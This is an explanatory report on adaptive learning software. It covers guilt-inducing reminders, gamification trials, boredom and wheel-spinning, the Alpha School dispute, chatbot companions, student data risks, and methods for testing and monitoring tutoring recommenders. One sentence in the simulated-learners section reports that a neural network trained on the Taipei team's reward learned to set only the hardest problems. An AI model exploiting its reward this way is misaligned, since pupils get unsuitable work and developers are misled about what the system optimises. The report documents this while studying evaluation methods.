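If the penalty were 0.08 with a half-life of ten days, the general reminder's score would fall to about 0.03 the day after a learner sees it and recover to 0.06 by the tenth day. The algorithm usually sends a high-scoring reminder but sometimes tries others. Yancey and Settles reported that the algorithm increased the number of daily users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%.

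Under this objective, a lesson done out of guilt counts as much as one the learner wanted to do. Duolingo jokes on its blog that most people have probably felt a bit guilty about swiping a reminder away, and the engineer Vicki Boykis writes that a reminder she often gets makes her feel "super guilty". These are only anecdotes, but the measures Boykis lists from the paper, such as lessons completed and retention, could not show how common this guilt is.

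### What experiments with game features have found

Game features raise use more reliably than they raise performance. *Gamification Box* (2026) cites several studies in which points, badges and rankings increased motivation or engagement, but also a 2023 study in which scoreboards, points and levels made no significant difference to performance. Some features don't increase use either. *How Duolingo reignited user growth*, an insider's account in Lenny's Newsletter, describes a counter that limited learners' chances to answer before they had to restart the lesson. It changed neither retention nor the number of daily users.

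A randomised trial in Chile found both a large benefit and a harm. It tested Conecta Ideas, an online maths program, with fourth-graders in public primary schools in Santiago from March to November 2017 (Araya, 2024, *Evaluation of a gamification intensive math learning program*). Pupils did exercises in a computer lab twice a week and competed individually and in groups. *Does Gamification in Education Work?* (2019) reports large gains in maths. The IDB, a development bank that helped fund the evaluation, equates these gains with half a year of classroom work.

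*Does gamification in education work?* reports that the program also increased pupils' anxiety about maths and made them less keen on teamwork, though more of them came to believe that effort can raise intelligence. An evaluation that collected only exam scores would have missed the anxiety. The competitions may not have caused it, because the trial tested the whole program, and extra practice or more frequent evidence of mistakes could also make a child anxious. Switching the competitions off for a random half of the classes would help show whether they contributed.

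Public ranking may matter more than competition itself. *Gamit! Icing on the Cake for Mathematics Gamification*, a study of 454 high school students, found lower anxiety and better attitudes to maths with a platform that kept class rankings anonymous. The study did not assign students at random, so its evidence is weaker than the Chilean trial's. Personality probably matters too. In *Gamification with Purpose* (2025), learners who liked leaderboards generally considered themselves competitive, and one said that a leaderboard can motivate or demotivate people depending on how competitive they are. A program could therefore let each pupil hide the leaderboard.

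### Boredom, confusion and frustration

The difficulty of the work a recommender chooses also affects how learners feel. *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2011) studied high school and university students in the Philippines and the United States as they used a conversational tutor, a maths tutor or a puzzle game. On average, students spent 60% of the time concentrating and 13% confused. Boredom and frustration each took up 4% to 6%.

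Boredom lasted longest. The researchers measured how likely a bored student was to be bored again at the next observation, allowing for how often she was bored in general:

L = [P(bored next, if bored now) − P(bored)] ÷ [1 − P(bored)]

An L of 0 means that being bored now doesn't change a student's chance of being bored at the next check, and an L of 1 means that boredom always continues. In the maths tutor, where observers checked on each student about every three minutes, L was 0.21 for boredom and 0.07 for frustration. A student who spends 5% of her time in each state would have a 25% chance of still being bored at the next check and a 12% chance of still being frustrated.

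Bored students in the maths tutor were also more likely to "game the system" by guessing systematically or clicking through hints until the answer appeared. None of the 39 students who became frustrated did this at the next observation. In the puzzle game, the link between boredom and gaming the system was not significant overall. Where the link exists, boredom and gaming could reinforce each other. If Ruth guesses because her work is too easy, the learner model may treat her wrong guesses as lack of skill and choose even easier work.

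The later studies that Zambrano and colleagues review in *Emotions in Action* consistently link boredom to worse learning. Most studies of frustration found no clear relationship with learning, while confusion tended to help when it was brief and the learner resolved it. Some frustration is a natural part of learning because learners have to discover that a method fails before they will look for a better one. Ruth, for example, may well be annoyed to find that her answer to 1/3 + 1/2 is smaller than 1/2. A program that removed every such moment would also remove the desirable difficulties that help people remember.

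It is much harder to say what software should do when a learner becomes frustrated. In an earlier study of Crystal Island, a game about diagnosing a disease outbreak, frustrated students who took a break to explore the virtual world learned more. When Zambrano and colleagues studied 122 middle-schoolers playing the same game, those who wandered outside while frustrated tended to learn less. Neither finding comes from an experiment that told frustrated students what to do. The newer study tested 175 correlations, of which 19 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about nine, and none of the 19 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Some of the links are probably real, but nobody can tell which, so they are a poor basis for an automatic rule.

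### Wheel-spinning

Frustration does more harm when practice never leads to success. In 2013 Joseph Beck and Yue Gong introduced the term "wheel-spinning" for learners who keep practising a skill without mastering it. Under their usual definition, a learner is wheel-spinning if she has attempted a skill ten times without getting three correct answers in a row. *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning* (Wan and Beck, 2015) reports that in Beck and Gong's original data, this described 31% of student-skill pairs in a cognitive tutor and 38% in ASSISTments. In Wan and Beck's own data from 7,591 ASSISTments users, the rate was about 20%.

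The rate of wheel-spinning depends heavily on the program and the definition. *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared the usual definition with one that uses Bayesian knowledge tracing, under which a learner is wheel-spinning if the model's predictions stabilize before she reaches mastery.

| Data | No three correct in a row within ten attempts | Predictions settle below mastery |
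|---|---|---|
| MATHia algebra, first section | 6.6% | 24.2% |
| MATHia algebra, second section | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Geometry tutor | 10.2% | 13.2% |

Both definitions flagged only 14% to 42% of the cases that at least one of them flagged. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) applied a version of the first definition to samples from Eedi and a later ASSISTments dataset and found no wheel-spinning. A publisher's figure for wheel-spinning therefore means little without the definition used.

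The ten-attempt rule can also flag slow learners as making no progress. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners who had a 5% chance of learning a skill from each exercise. Such a learner has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of acquiring the skill within ten exercises, so the rule would flag most of them, even though the next exercise is as likely to teach them as the first. Beck and Gong argued, however, that real learners who don't master a skill quickly probably never will, in which case more of the same exercises would seldom help.

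Missing background knowledge is one likely cause of wheel-spinning. Wan and Beck found it in about 50% of cases among the fifth of students with the weakest prerequisite skills and 10% among the strongest fifth. They give the example of a student who can't add fractions because she doesn't understand equivalent fractions, which is Ruth's situation. But students' results on two randomly chosen skills predicted wheel-spinning about as well as their results on the prerequisites, so part of the pattern may reflect general ability or diligence.

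Wheel-spinning seems to reduce motivation more than low motivation causes wheel-spinning. In *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, Rodrigo and Beck (2014) analysed data on 116 students in the Philippines. They concluded that confusion leads to wheel-spinning, which in turn leads to gaming the system, and that boredom is not a cause. They based this on a statistical analysis of observations, not an experiment. EdSurge (2019) adds that students who repeatedly try without improving may become less willing to persist.

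Software can often detect wheel-spinning early. After four steps, Zhang and colleagues' most consistent detector found 64% of the cases under the ten-attempt rule, and 77% of its warnings were correct. Under the other definition, the figures were 81% and 91%. But in the second MATHia section, where wheel-spinning was rare, all the detectors missed most of the cases under the ten-attempt rule, though they did reasonably well under the other definition. Detection is useful only if the program then responds effectively. Rodrigo and Beck found that an animated helper called Scooter the Tutor had no effect on wheel-spinning. Ruth would probably benefit more from a lesson on equivalent fractions or ten minutes with her teacher than from an eleventh addition problem.

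### Fixed paths and labels

Most school programs give pupils little choice over their next lesson, which can reduce motivation even when the lesson is good. Self-determination theory holds that people are most motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and in control of what they do. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) applies the theory to pupils who get their answers from an outside chatbot. It predicts that blocking this would cause a backlash, and suggests that a tutor should instead invite the pupil to explain her answer or try a similar problem together.

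Giving learners complete control can reduce how much they learn. In Atkinson's experiment with German vocabulary, students who chose their own words learned less than those whose words the computer chose. A compromise is to let learners choose among items of similar value. If three lessons would teach Ruth an expected 0.050, 0.048 and 0.047 units, letting her choose reduces the expected learning from that lesson by at most 6%. She may easily make that up if having a choice makes her work harder.

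Software can also label a pupil. The label may be explicit, such as a warning on a teacher's screen, or a pupil may infer it, as when a ten-year-old notices that her lessons use cartoons meant for younger children. A label might lower her confidence or her teacher's expectations. The psychologists Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed decades of research in 2005 and concluded that teachers' expectations do affect pupils' results, but that the effects are typically small and may be larger for pupils from stigmatised groups. In Wisconsin, the comparison of students just above and below the cut-off for a dropout warning gave no sign that the label reduced graduation. This result doesn't rule out harm to students' confidence, since a student can lose confidence and still graduate.

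A label does most harm when it treats temporary behaviour as a lasting trait. *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (2026) proposes a "trait-like" measure of how quickly a student typically moves from step to step, adjusted for the difficulty of the steps. The paper notes that a weaker student who takes a long time may be either idle or struggling. A teacher who sees only the label "slow" may tell a student to concentrate when she needs an explanation. Labels should therefore expire unless new evidence supports them, and teachers should be able to see the answers they are based on.

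### Alpha School

Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, uses adaptive software for much of its teaching. Pupils spend about two hours each morning on academic lessons on a laptop and the rest of the day in workshops on practical skills. Adults, whom the school calls guides, motivate and support them. Fortune (2026) reported that the chain had more than 1,200 pupils in September 2026, and Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026) reported that it was expanding to 50 campuses.

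The most detailed reports of stress come from its campus in Brownsville, Texas. *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, a CNN investigation (Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, 2026), describes documents from the 2023–24 school year in which about half a dozen families raised concerns about the teaching or anxiety. Some parents said their children, sometimes in tears, stayed up late or logged extra hours to improve their figures. One mother said her two daughters met their targets but lost their curiosity, and that she found they had fallen behind when she moved them to a public school.

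Another Brownsville mother said her three children had thrived. Her youngest improved rapidly at reading and chose to do extra work at home. She also said changes to the apps had helped reduce stress, though she still saw a role for a teacher who could step in.

Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that Brownsville began with a part-homeschool model that was "confusing and ineffective" but has since changed completely, so it would be unfair to judge today's schools by those years. It also said that many families at all its campuses have had positive experiences.

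The parents' accounts show that some children were distressed, but not how many, or whether they would have been happier elsewhere. Benchmarks could plausibly cause stress in such a system. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* reports that pupils work for longer than two hours if they miss theirs. In simulations by Tschiatschek and colleagues, slow learners needed about four times as many exercises as fast ones to learn the same skills. A daily target that takes a fast learner half an hour could take a slow one two hours. Basing the target on time, or on progress from the pupil's own starting point, would avoid this.

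The quality of the lessons is also in dispute. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reported that, according to internal documents, the school's AI produced faulty lesson plans that sometimes did "more harm than good". A reporter told WBUR that pupils had been given illogical multiple-choice questions. Alpha's spokesperson told Scientific American that its learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything" to improve it. Carl Hendrick, one of those scientists, conceded that the model is "not perfect" but argued that the quality of ordinary teaching varies enormously too.

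Alpha says its pupils learn twice as fast as others and cites their results on MAP, a standardised test that many American schools use. Andrew McEachin, a researcher who helped develop the MAP system, told Scientific American that strong scores may reflect who attends the school. Alpha's families pay tens of thousands of dollars a year, so they are not typical. Alpha has not released the underlying data, and Victor Lee of Stanford University told CNN that the school refuses to allow independent research. Alpha replied that its outside critics are unfamiliar with its approach and that it has hired leading experts to assess its results.

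Even interviews with pupils have been hard to conduct freely. Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education* reports that Alpha staff listened in on its interviews and later threatened to withdraw parental permission to use them. The school said families were uncomfortable with questions about the merits of its model. An anonymous wellbeing survey that included former pupils would be more informative than testimony from either side. An independent team could run one in the public schools in Houston and Springfield, Massachusetts, where Alpha is beginning to test versions of its model.

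### Tutors that act as companions

A chatbot tutor that remembers a pupil's worries, praises her and is available all night may become a companion as well as a teacher. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. These figures cover all kinds of AI companion, so the share of teenagers who become attached to a chatbot tutor is probably much smaller.

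Surveys often find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier, but lonely people may just be more likely to seek out chatbots. Suppose that 20% of pupils are lonely, that 40% of lonely pupils and 15% of the others use a companion chatbot, and that using it has no effect on loneliness. Out of 1,000 pupils, 80 lonely ones and 120 others would use it. Loneliness would then be more common among users (80 of 200, or 40%) than among non-users (120 of 800, or 15%).

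In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so this does not show that heavier use was the cause. Being assigned to discuss personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence, compared with open-ended conversation. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether having one makes people lonelier, and the results may not apply to children.

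Designers can still reduce the risk while the evidence is uncertain. For example, a tutoring system can explain fractions without telling a pupil that it missed her over the weekend. England's safety standards of January 2026 discourage such human-like behaviour in school products. The education secretary, Phillipson, announced the standards in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit* and said that this behaviour can lead children to trust and confide in software too much. She also reported on a consultation with more than a thousand young people, who wanted AI to help teachers give personal feedback but did not want it to replace human contact.

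### What the software records

Fine-grained personalisation depends on detailed records. A program may store every answer, the time before each step, the hints a pupil opened, her drafts and everything she typed to a chatbot. The chats can be the most revealing, because a pupil who asks for help with an essay about her family may describe a divorce or an illness.

Some systems also estimate pupils' emotions. One approach uses cameras, microphones or sensors, and European Union law now largely bans it in schools. Another uses only the log of what pupils do in the program. Researchers collect examples of each emotional state by observing pupils or asking them how they feel, then train a model to find patterns in the clicks and pauses around those moments. The detectors in *Emotions in Action* estimate the probability of each state for every 20 seconds of play. Pupils may not realise that a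 program can estimate their emotions without a camera.

Such estimates produce many false alarms when an emotion is uncommon. Suppose pupils are frustrated in 50 of 1,000 intervals, and a detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are right. Baker and colleagues also note that people show emotion differently across cultures and ages, so a detector that works for one group may fail for another.

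Errors of this kind can drive learners away. *When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning* (2026) studied an online course that monitored learners' focus and interrupted them when it judged that they were distracted. Eighteen learners commented on the monitoring. Those who complained said that the system mistook ordinary actions for distraction and that the interruptions were too disruptive, but none objected to being observed. Seven of the 18 had dropped out, and four of those seven gave the monitoring as their main reason for leaving. But four of the 11 who stayed had only good things to say about it, for instance that it stopped them from multitasking.

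Once a company holds detailed records, it may misuse or lose them. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Edmodo, a classroom platform, of collecting children's data without proper parental consent and using it for advertising. Edmodo agreed to a settlement with a $6 million penalty. In December 2024 an attacker broke into PowerSchool, whose software stores school records across North America, and copied data on tens of millions of students, in some cases including medical details. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but schools received new extortion demands a few months later. Students can't change their medical history or past grades after a leak, as they could a stolen password.

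More intrusive data often adds only a little accuracy. Zhang and colleagues built one wheel-spinning detector with 28 kinds of student data and another with only the share of correct answers. After the first few steps, the simple one was nearly as good in most of their tests. In the Taipei trial, information from chats and code helped predict who was a fast learner, but in simulations it raised the algorithm's reward by less than 1%. Developers can run the same comparison for each kind of data and stop collecting any that doesn't usefully improve the choice of lesson. They can also keep a summary, such as "needs help with equivalent fractions", and delete the conversation it came from.

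Safety is the best argument for reading pupils' chats. *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* (Chantler-Hicks) reports that the English standards call for school products to look for references to self-harm and spikes in night-time use, and to alert staff. A system can't do this without examining what pupils write and when. But pupils who know staff may see their messages might stop asking for help, or turn to a chatbot their school doesn't monitor. Schools can limit this risk by telling pupils in advance what triggers an alert and who will read it, and by not using the same messages to grade them or choose their lessons.

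## Testing before release and monitoring in use

Some faults in a recommender, such as moving slow learners on too soon or making anxious children more anxious, will not show up in a demonstration. Developers can look for them by testing the system on past data and simulated learners, having experts review it, running a small supervised pilot and then a randomised trial, and monitoring it once schools use it. The early checks are inexpensive and put no children at risk, but they reveal little about learning. To find out more, developers have to expose more children to a system that may turn out to be bad.

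### Accuracy on past data

Developers usually begin by withholding part of the log from the program and measuring how well it predicts that part. They should withhold all of some pupils' answers rather than a few answers from every pupil. Otherwise, they test the program only on pupils whose other answers it was trained on.

This check takes minutes and exposes a broken learner model, but accurate predictions do not guarantee good recommendations. Bauer, Said and Zangerle, in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, record a specialist's warning that accuracy scores may correlate only weakly with the quality users perceive. Fairness scores have a similar weakness because, as Rampisela notes, most research on fair recommenders calculates them from past data, which makes them proxies for how a system treats people.

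### Why past data misleads about new recommendations

Developers also want to know what would have happened if the pupils in the log had used a different recommender. Off-policy evaluation estimates this by giving more weight to the pupils who happened to see what the new system would have shown them:

estimated result = average of (new policy's chance of picking the item ÷ old policy's chance of picking it) × pupil's result

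Suppose the old program chose at random between an easy game and a worked example for 1,000 pupils like Ruth, and a new version would show the worked example to 80% of them. The developer wants to predict how many would pass a quiz next week with the new version. The precision of the prediction depends on how many pupils saw the worked example under the old program.

| Pupils who saw the worked example | Weight on each | Change in the predicted pass rate if one more of them passes | Effective sample size |
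|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 | 0.16 points | 735 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.8 points | 155 |
| 5 | 160 | 16 points | 8 |
| 0 | undefined | no prediction possible | 0 |

The effective sample size is (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights). It is roughly the number of pupils who would have to use the new version to give an equally precise estimate. When only five of the 1,000 pupils in a log saw the worked example, the effective sample size is about eight, and one lucky guess changes the prediction by 16 percentage points.

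The calculation also assumes that pupils were shown items at random. If the old program gave the worked example only to strong pupils, the log contains no evidence about how Ruth would do with it, however many strong pupils saw it. Many recommenders always pick the top-scoring item, which leaves the same gap. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that existing methods can't evaluate new items, or items the old system rarely tried, because the log has no results for them.

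One way round the problem is to predict the missing results with a model of learning, but the estimate is then only as good as the model. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reweighting real results on four large logs, scoring each policy by the difficulty of the exercises that students got right. On a 2009 log from ASSISTments, a policy that was ideal according to the student model scored 0.79 when the model predicted the results, about 21% above the existing system's 0.65. When the researchers reweighted students' real results instead, the same policy scored 0.54, about 16% below the existing system's 0.64.

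The ASSISTments log held little evidence about harder work because the system had given students of all abilities a narrow range of difficulties. The student model also fitted this log worst. On the other three logs, the best new policies scored 22% to 39% above the existing systems. Girard and colleagues point out that their score rewards success on hard exercises and does not measure learning gains. They treat agreement between the methods as a sign of reliability, and report that the methods disagree more when a new policy differs more from the old one.

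Screening ideas this way is still worthwhile because experiments are expensive and, as *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) notes, new ways of teaching often bring no improvement when tested. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used past data to choose policies for a fractions game, then tried the best ones on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy beat both random and expert choices, improving a measure of achievement in the game by 32%. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) were able to assess 43,000 hints and other forms of help because so many students had used the system.

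A developer can make future logs more useful for testing other policies by having the program choose at random among a few suitable items a small part of the time and record the probability of each choice. Chung and colleagues in Taipei could not use the logs from their main trial this way because neither the fixed nor the adaptive order varied at random, so they had to rely on their pilot.

### Simulated learners

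Simulated learners can try items that no real pupil has seen. They are most useful for finding faults. A developer can run the program with a simulated pupil who guesses every answer, one who learns very slowly and one who copies from a chatbot, and check whether any of them gets stuck or moves on without learning the skill. In the Taipei team's simulations, a neural network trained on the team's reward learned to set only the hardest problems, a fault that appeared without affecting any real pupils.

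Language models can now simulate pupils in conversation, but the simulations may be unrealistic. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, warn that fluent conversation can hide unrealistic mistakes and learning. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which simulated students differed systematically from real ones in how often they solved problems and what errors they made. In another study it cites, instructors found the simulated students too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat. A tutoring system that works well with such students might fail with a bored twelve-year-old who gives very short answers.

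Some simulations are more convincing. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi (2026) report that experts in a blind comparison found simulated errors functionally indistinguishable from real ones. But the simulated errors were less like real students' errors on the problems students struggled with most, which are the problems where a tutor most needs testing.

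A simulator may make the same mistakes as a real learner but learn differently. *StudentSim* trains each simulator on one real learner's records and checks it against records held back from training. This tests whether the simulator behaves like that learner, but only an experiment with real learners can establish whether it would respond to a new explanation as the learner would.

### Expert review and a supervised pilot

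Experts can catch wrong answers, confusing wording and exercises filed under the wrong skill. For the Taipei course, a language model wrote about 500 problems, and a script checked that each question, solution and test agreed. Six people then reviewed the problems that passed. This kind of review is thorough for a fixed set of exercises, but a chatbot writes new text for every pupil, so experts can check only a sample. Experts also cannot reliably tell from reading two good explanations which will teach more.

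A small pilot shows whether the program works in a real classroom. In the Taipei team's pilot with 52 students, faults in the data system kept the algorithm from updating reliably, so the researchers rebuilt the platform before the main trial. In the trial's first two weeks, heavy traffic on the government's login system caused delays and expired sessions, a problem that such a small pilot was unlikely to reveal.

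Supervision protects pupils while the risks are unknown, but it also limits what a pilot can show. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of LearnLM with 165 students in which a tutor checked the AI's messages, so the results do not apply to the same AI working alone.

A pilot without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If a problem affects a share p of pupils, the chance that none of 165 pupils experiences it is (1 − p)¹⁶⁵, which is 5% when p is 1.8%. A pilot of this size with no incidents therefore can't rule out a problem that affects 1.8% of pupils, or about 1,800 in a program with 100,000 users.

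### Designing the trial

A trial of a recommender should give both groups the same exercises, hints, chatbot and lesson time, and change only the rule that selects the next item. The Taipei trial did this, but most large trials compare a whole product with ordinary teaching. The comparison group's rule should be one a good school might use, such as an expert's sequence, because beating random order proves little.

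Pupils in both groups should take the main test without the program, and again some weeks later. Neither group should have practised the questions, and the markers should not know which group a pupil was in.

Researchers should analyse all the pupils they assigned, including those who hardly used the program. Dropping light users from one group would leave its keenest pupils to be compared with everyone in the other. Missing tests can do similar damage. Suppose a program has no effect and each group has 100 pupils with an average score of 50. If the 20 weakest pupils in the program's group, who would have averaged 30, give up and miss the test, the remaining 80 average 55:

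(100 × 50 − 20 × 30) ÷ 80 = 55

The program then appears to raise scores by five points. Researchers should therefore report how many pupils left each arm of the trial, with separate counts for groups such as poorer pupils and those new to English. Even if both arms have the same overall dropout rate, one could lose many pupils new to English and the other many fluent speakers.

Researchers should also name the outcomes before the trial starts. If a program has no effect and they test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. In *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, Brazão (2026) registered a British trial with a standardised maths test as its main outcome. Its other outcomes include pupils' confidence in their ability, motivation and attitudes to mistakes. The trial also compares two versions of an AI tutor,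 only one of which receives each student's past results and misconceptions, so it should help to show what personalisation adds.

For wellbeing, the plan should state in advance how much harm would be unacceptable, such as a 0.15 SD increase in anxiety, and require the whole confidence interval to fall below that limit. A finding of "no significant increase in anxiety" is not enough, because small trials often miss real increases.

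### Why one trial can't show fairness to small groups

In a trial with n pupils in two equal arms, the standard error of the effect, in SD, is about 2/√n. For the 770 students in the Taipei analysis:

standard error = 2 ÷ √770 = 0.072 SD

A trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% level if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). With 770 students, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is about 0.20 SD. The table applies the same calculation to groups within the sample. The last column covers the difference between a group's gain and everyone else's, which has a standard error of 2/√[n × s × (1 − s)], where n is the total number of students and s is the group's share of them.

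| Group's share of 770 students | Students | Smallest detectable gain within the group | Smallest detectable difference from everyone else's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 770 | 0.20 SD | – |
| Half | 385 | 0.29 SD | 0.40 SD |
| A quarter | about 193 | 0.40 SD | 0.47 SD |
| A tenth | 77 | 0.64 SD | 0.67 SD |

One ordinary trial cannot show that a recommender is fair to small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the sample and gets no benefit while other students gain 0.20 standard deviations (SD), the trial would probably find no significant difference in benefit. Detecting a gain of 0.20 SD within a group of that size requires about 784 of its members, or 7,840 students in all.

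Adjusting for a pre-test that explains half the variation in final scores lowers the minimum detectable gain for the smallest group in the table from 0.64 to 0.45 SD, which is still larger than most programs achieve.

Assigning whole classes makes the problem worse, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2026–27 trial of Eedi focused on low-income students, plans to include about 236 classes and 5,900 students. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, those students provide as much information as about 1,700 independent students. The smallest detectable effect is then about 0.13 SD overall, and about 0.25 SD for a group that makes up a tenth of every class.

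Researchers can get further by pooling several trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

pooled effect = sum of (effect ÷ standard error²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ standard error²)

Suppose three trials estimate the gain for pupils new to English as 0.30, −0.05 and 0.12 SD, with standard errors of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. The pooled gain is 0.14 SD with a standard error of 0.11, so even with three trials it is unclear whether these pupils benefit. Ten trials with 77 such pupils each would reduce the smallest detectable gain to 0.20 SD, or slightly more if the true effect varies between schools. But pooling works only if the trials define groups and measure outcomes in similar ways, and if researchers publish every group's result, including those too imprecise to mean much alone.

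### The Medly trials

In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) show how quickly teachers can run a randomised trial. They tested Medly, an AI tutor that gives practice and feedback for the GCSE exams English pupils take at about 16. Teachers ran 39 small trials in biology, chemistry and physics with pupils in Years 9 and 10. An online platform randomly assigned individual pupils and analysed the results, so teachers needed little statistical expertise and could not choose who got the software.

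For four weeks, one group did a 30-minute Medly activity each week. The other group spent the same time revising the same topic with any other resource. The comparison was demanding because some pupils in the second group used other digital platforms. Everyone took a test before and after.

| | Pupils tested at the end | Gain from Medly | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 644 | 0.33 SD | 0.18 to 0.48 |
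| Physics | 312 | 0.31 SD | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| Chemistry | 217 | 0.32 SD | 0.06 to 0.58 |
| Biology | 115 | 0.52 SD | 0.19 to 0.84 |

The overall gain was about two and a half marks out of 35. The differences between subjects could easily be due to chance.

Pupils eligible for free school meals gained 0.28 SD (−0.04 to 0.59) and other pupils gained 0.35 SD (0.18 to 0.52). Harrison and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect differed by disadvantage, but the confidence interval for the difference extended 2.8 marks either side of the estimate, more than the average gain. The trial is therefore consistent with equal benefit and with a large gap in either direction.

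Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 31% missed the second (33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group). By a rough calculation, if the extra pupils who stayed in the Medly group were its highest scorers, leaving them out would lower the estimated gain by about 0.15 SD, or nearly half. The difference in dropout rates alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, though different kinds of pupils may also have dropped out of each group.

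The trials used a test on one topic, not a standard examination. An AI marked it and class teachers checked the marks. Medly gives practice in written answers, so its pupils may have had more practice at this kind of question than those who revised in other ways. Medly paid for the evaluation and provided the participating schools, which were already using its platform. The trials compared the whole product with ordinary revision, so they can't show whether its choice of exercises helped.

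The researchers call their result a "provisional causal signal", which seems right. The trial provides much better evidence than usage figures do. Another team could repeat it in a few months with an independent test and a delayed test.

### Are trials too slow for software that changes monthly?

Developers can fairly object that a trial may take two years, by which time the product has a new language model, new exercises and a different interface. The result may be correct for a version that no longer exists. Harrison and colleagues accept this objection and propose repeating small trials as the software changes. The first trial gives an early estimate, later ones test whether it holds for new versions and schools, and the combined results show how much the effect varies. Each trial has to record the version it tested and how teachers used it.

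The language model may change every few months, but the product still gives pupils practice, finds their weak points and provides feedback, so earlier trials remain informative about those functions. An update that redesigns a menu doesn't need a new trial, but one that changes the objective or the selection policy probably does.

A large company can also keep a small comparison group permanently. Suppose it has 20,000 pupils and, with permission, randomly assigns 1,000 to a good fixed sequence for a term. The formula for unequal groups gives a standard error of √(1/1,000 + 1/19,000), or about 0.03 SD, so the company could detect an effect of 0.09 SD. It would have a new estimate every term, though each would be an average over all the versions released that term.

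Statistical methods may shorten the wait further. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) predicts a new policy's long-term results from its first steps and the full records of earlier policies. This can't work if the new policy leads learners into situations that the earlier records don't cover. Some effects also take time to appear whatever the method, so a four-week trial can't show whether a ten-year-old will still want to study maths next year.

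If a company changes its selection policy too often for anyone to test it, schools can reasonably ask for fewer changes during the school year.

### Monitoring in use

Once a program is in schools, the company should measure learning in the same logs it uses to track clicks. NamazApp does this by linking each quiz to the learning outcome it tests. Askarbekuly and colleagues note that these links also show which outcomes have too few tests.

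If a random sample of pupils also takes a short unassisted quiz, the company can set an alert for when a group's results fall. Suppose 50 pupils who are new to English take the quiz each month and 70% normally pass. The monthly pass rate would vary by chance, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. An alert set two standard errors below normal would go off when 56% or fewer passed. If the company tracks 20 such groups for ten months, it can expect four or five false alarms a year. But if the true pass rate fell to 60%, the alert would go off in only about one month in three.

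A stricter alert would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. Combining four months of results would raise the chance of detecting the fall to about 85%, but pupils would have used a worse program for those four months. A sensible compromise is to look at the group's lessons and talk to teachers after a first alert, but require stronger evidence before changing the system for everyone.

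Teachers notice some problems before they appear in the statistics. They should be able to replace any recommendation, and the program should record what it recommended, what the teacher chose and why. If teachers keep overriding lessons on one skill, the map of prerequisites may be wrong. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because teachers may agree with the recommendations or be too busy to check them.

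Teachers, pupils and parents also need a simple way to report incidents, such as an upsetting chatbot message, a wrong answer or a child stuck on one skill for weeks. A useful report includes the software version, what the pupil saw, the learner model's estimate at the time and how the company responded. The company should tell other schools if the same fault could affect them.

After each update to the learner model or chatbot, developers can rerun a fixed set of past learner histories and pupils' questions and have someone read the cases where the output changed. They should also check mastery thresholds, because the same threshold can pass far more or far fewer pupils under a new learner model. If a supplier can change the chatbot's underlying language model without notice, pupils may use the new version before the developers have tested it, so the contract should let the developers choose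 when to switch.

Experiments on children need limits even when they could improve the product. A competent teacher should be willing to use every option being tested, and the experiment should involve no more pupils than the question requires and stop once one option is clearly worse. Testing which reminder makes a child feel guiltiest would fail the first condition. Practice on consent varies. Students in the Taipei trial gave informed consent, while head teachers consented for the Medly trials because the activities were routine and low-risk. Harrison and colleagues note that requiring parents to opt in can bias a study by changing which pupils take part. That is a good reason to use a lighter consent process when comparing two ordinary revision activities, but not when an experiment could distress a child or collects sensitive data.

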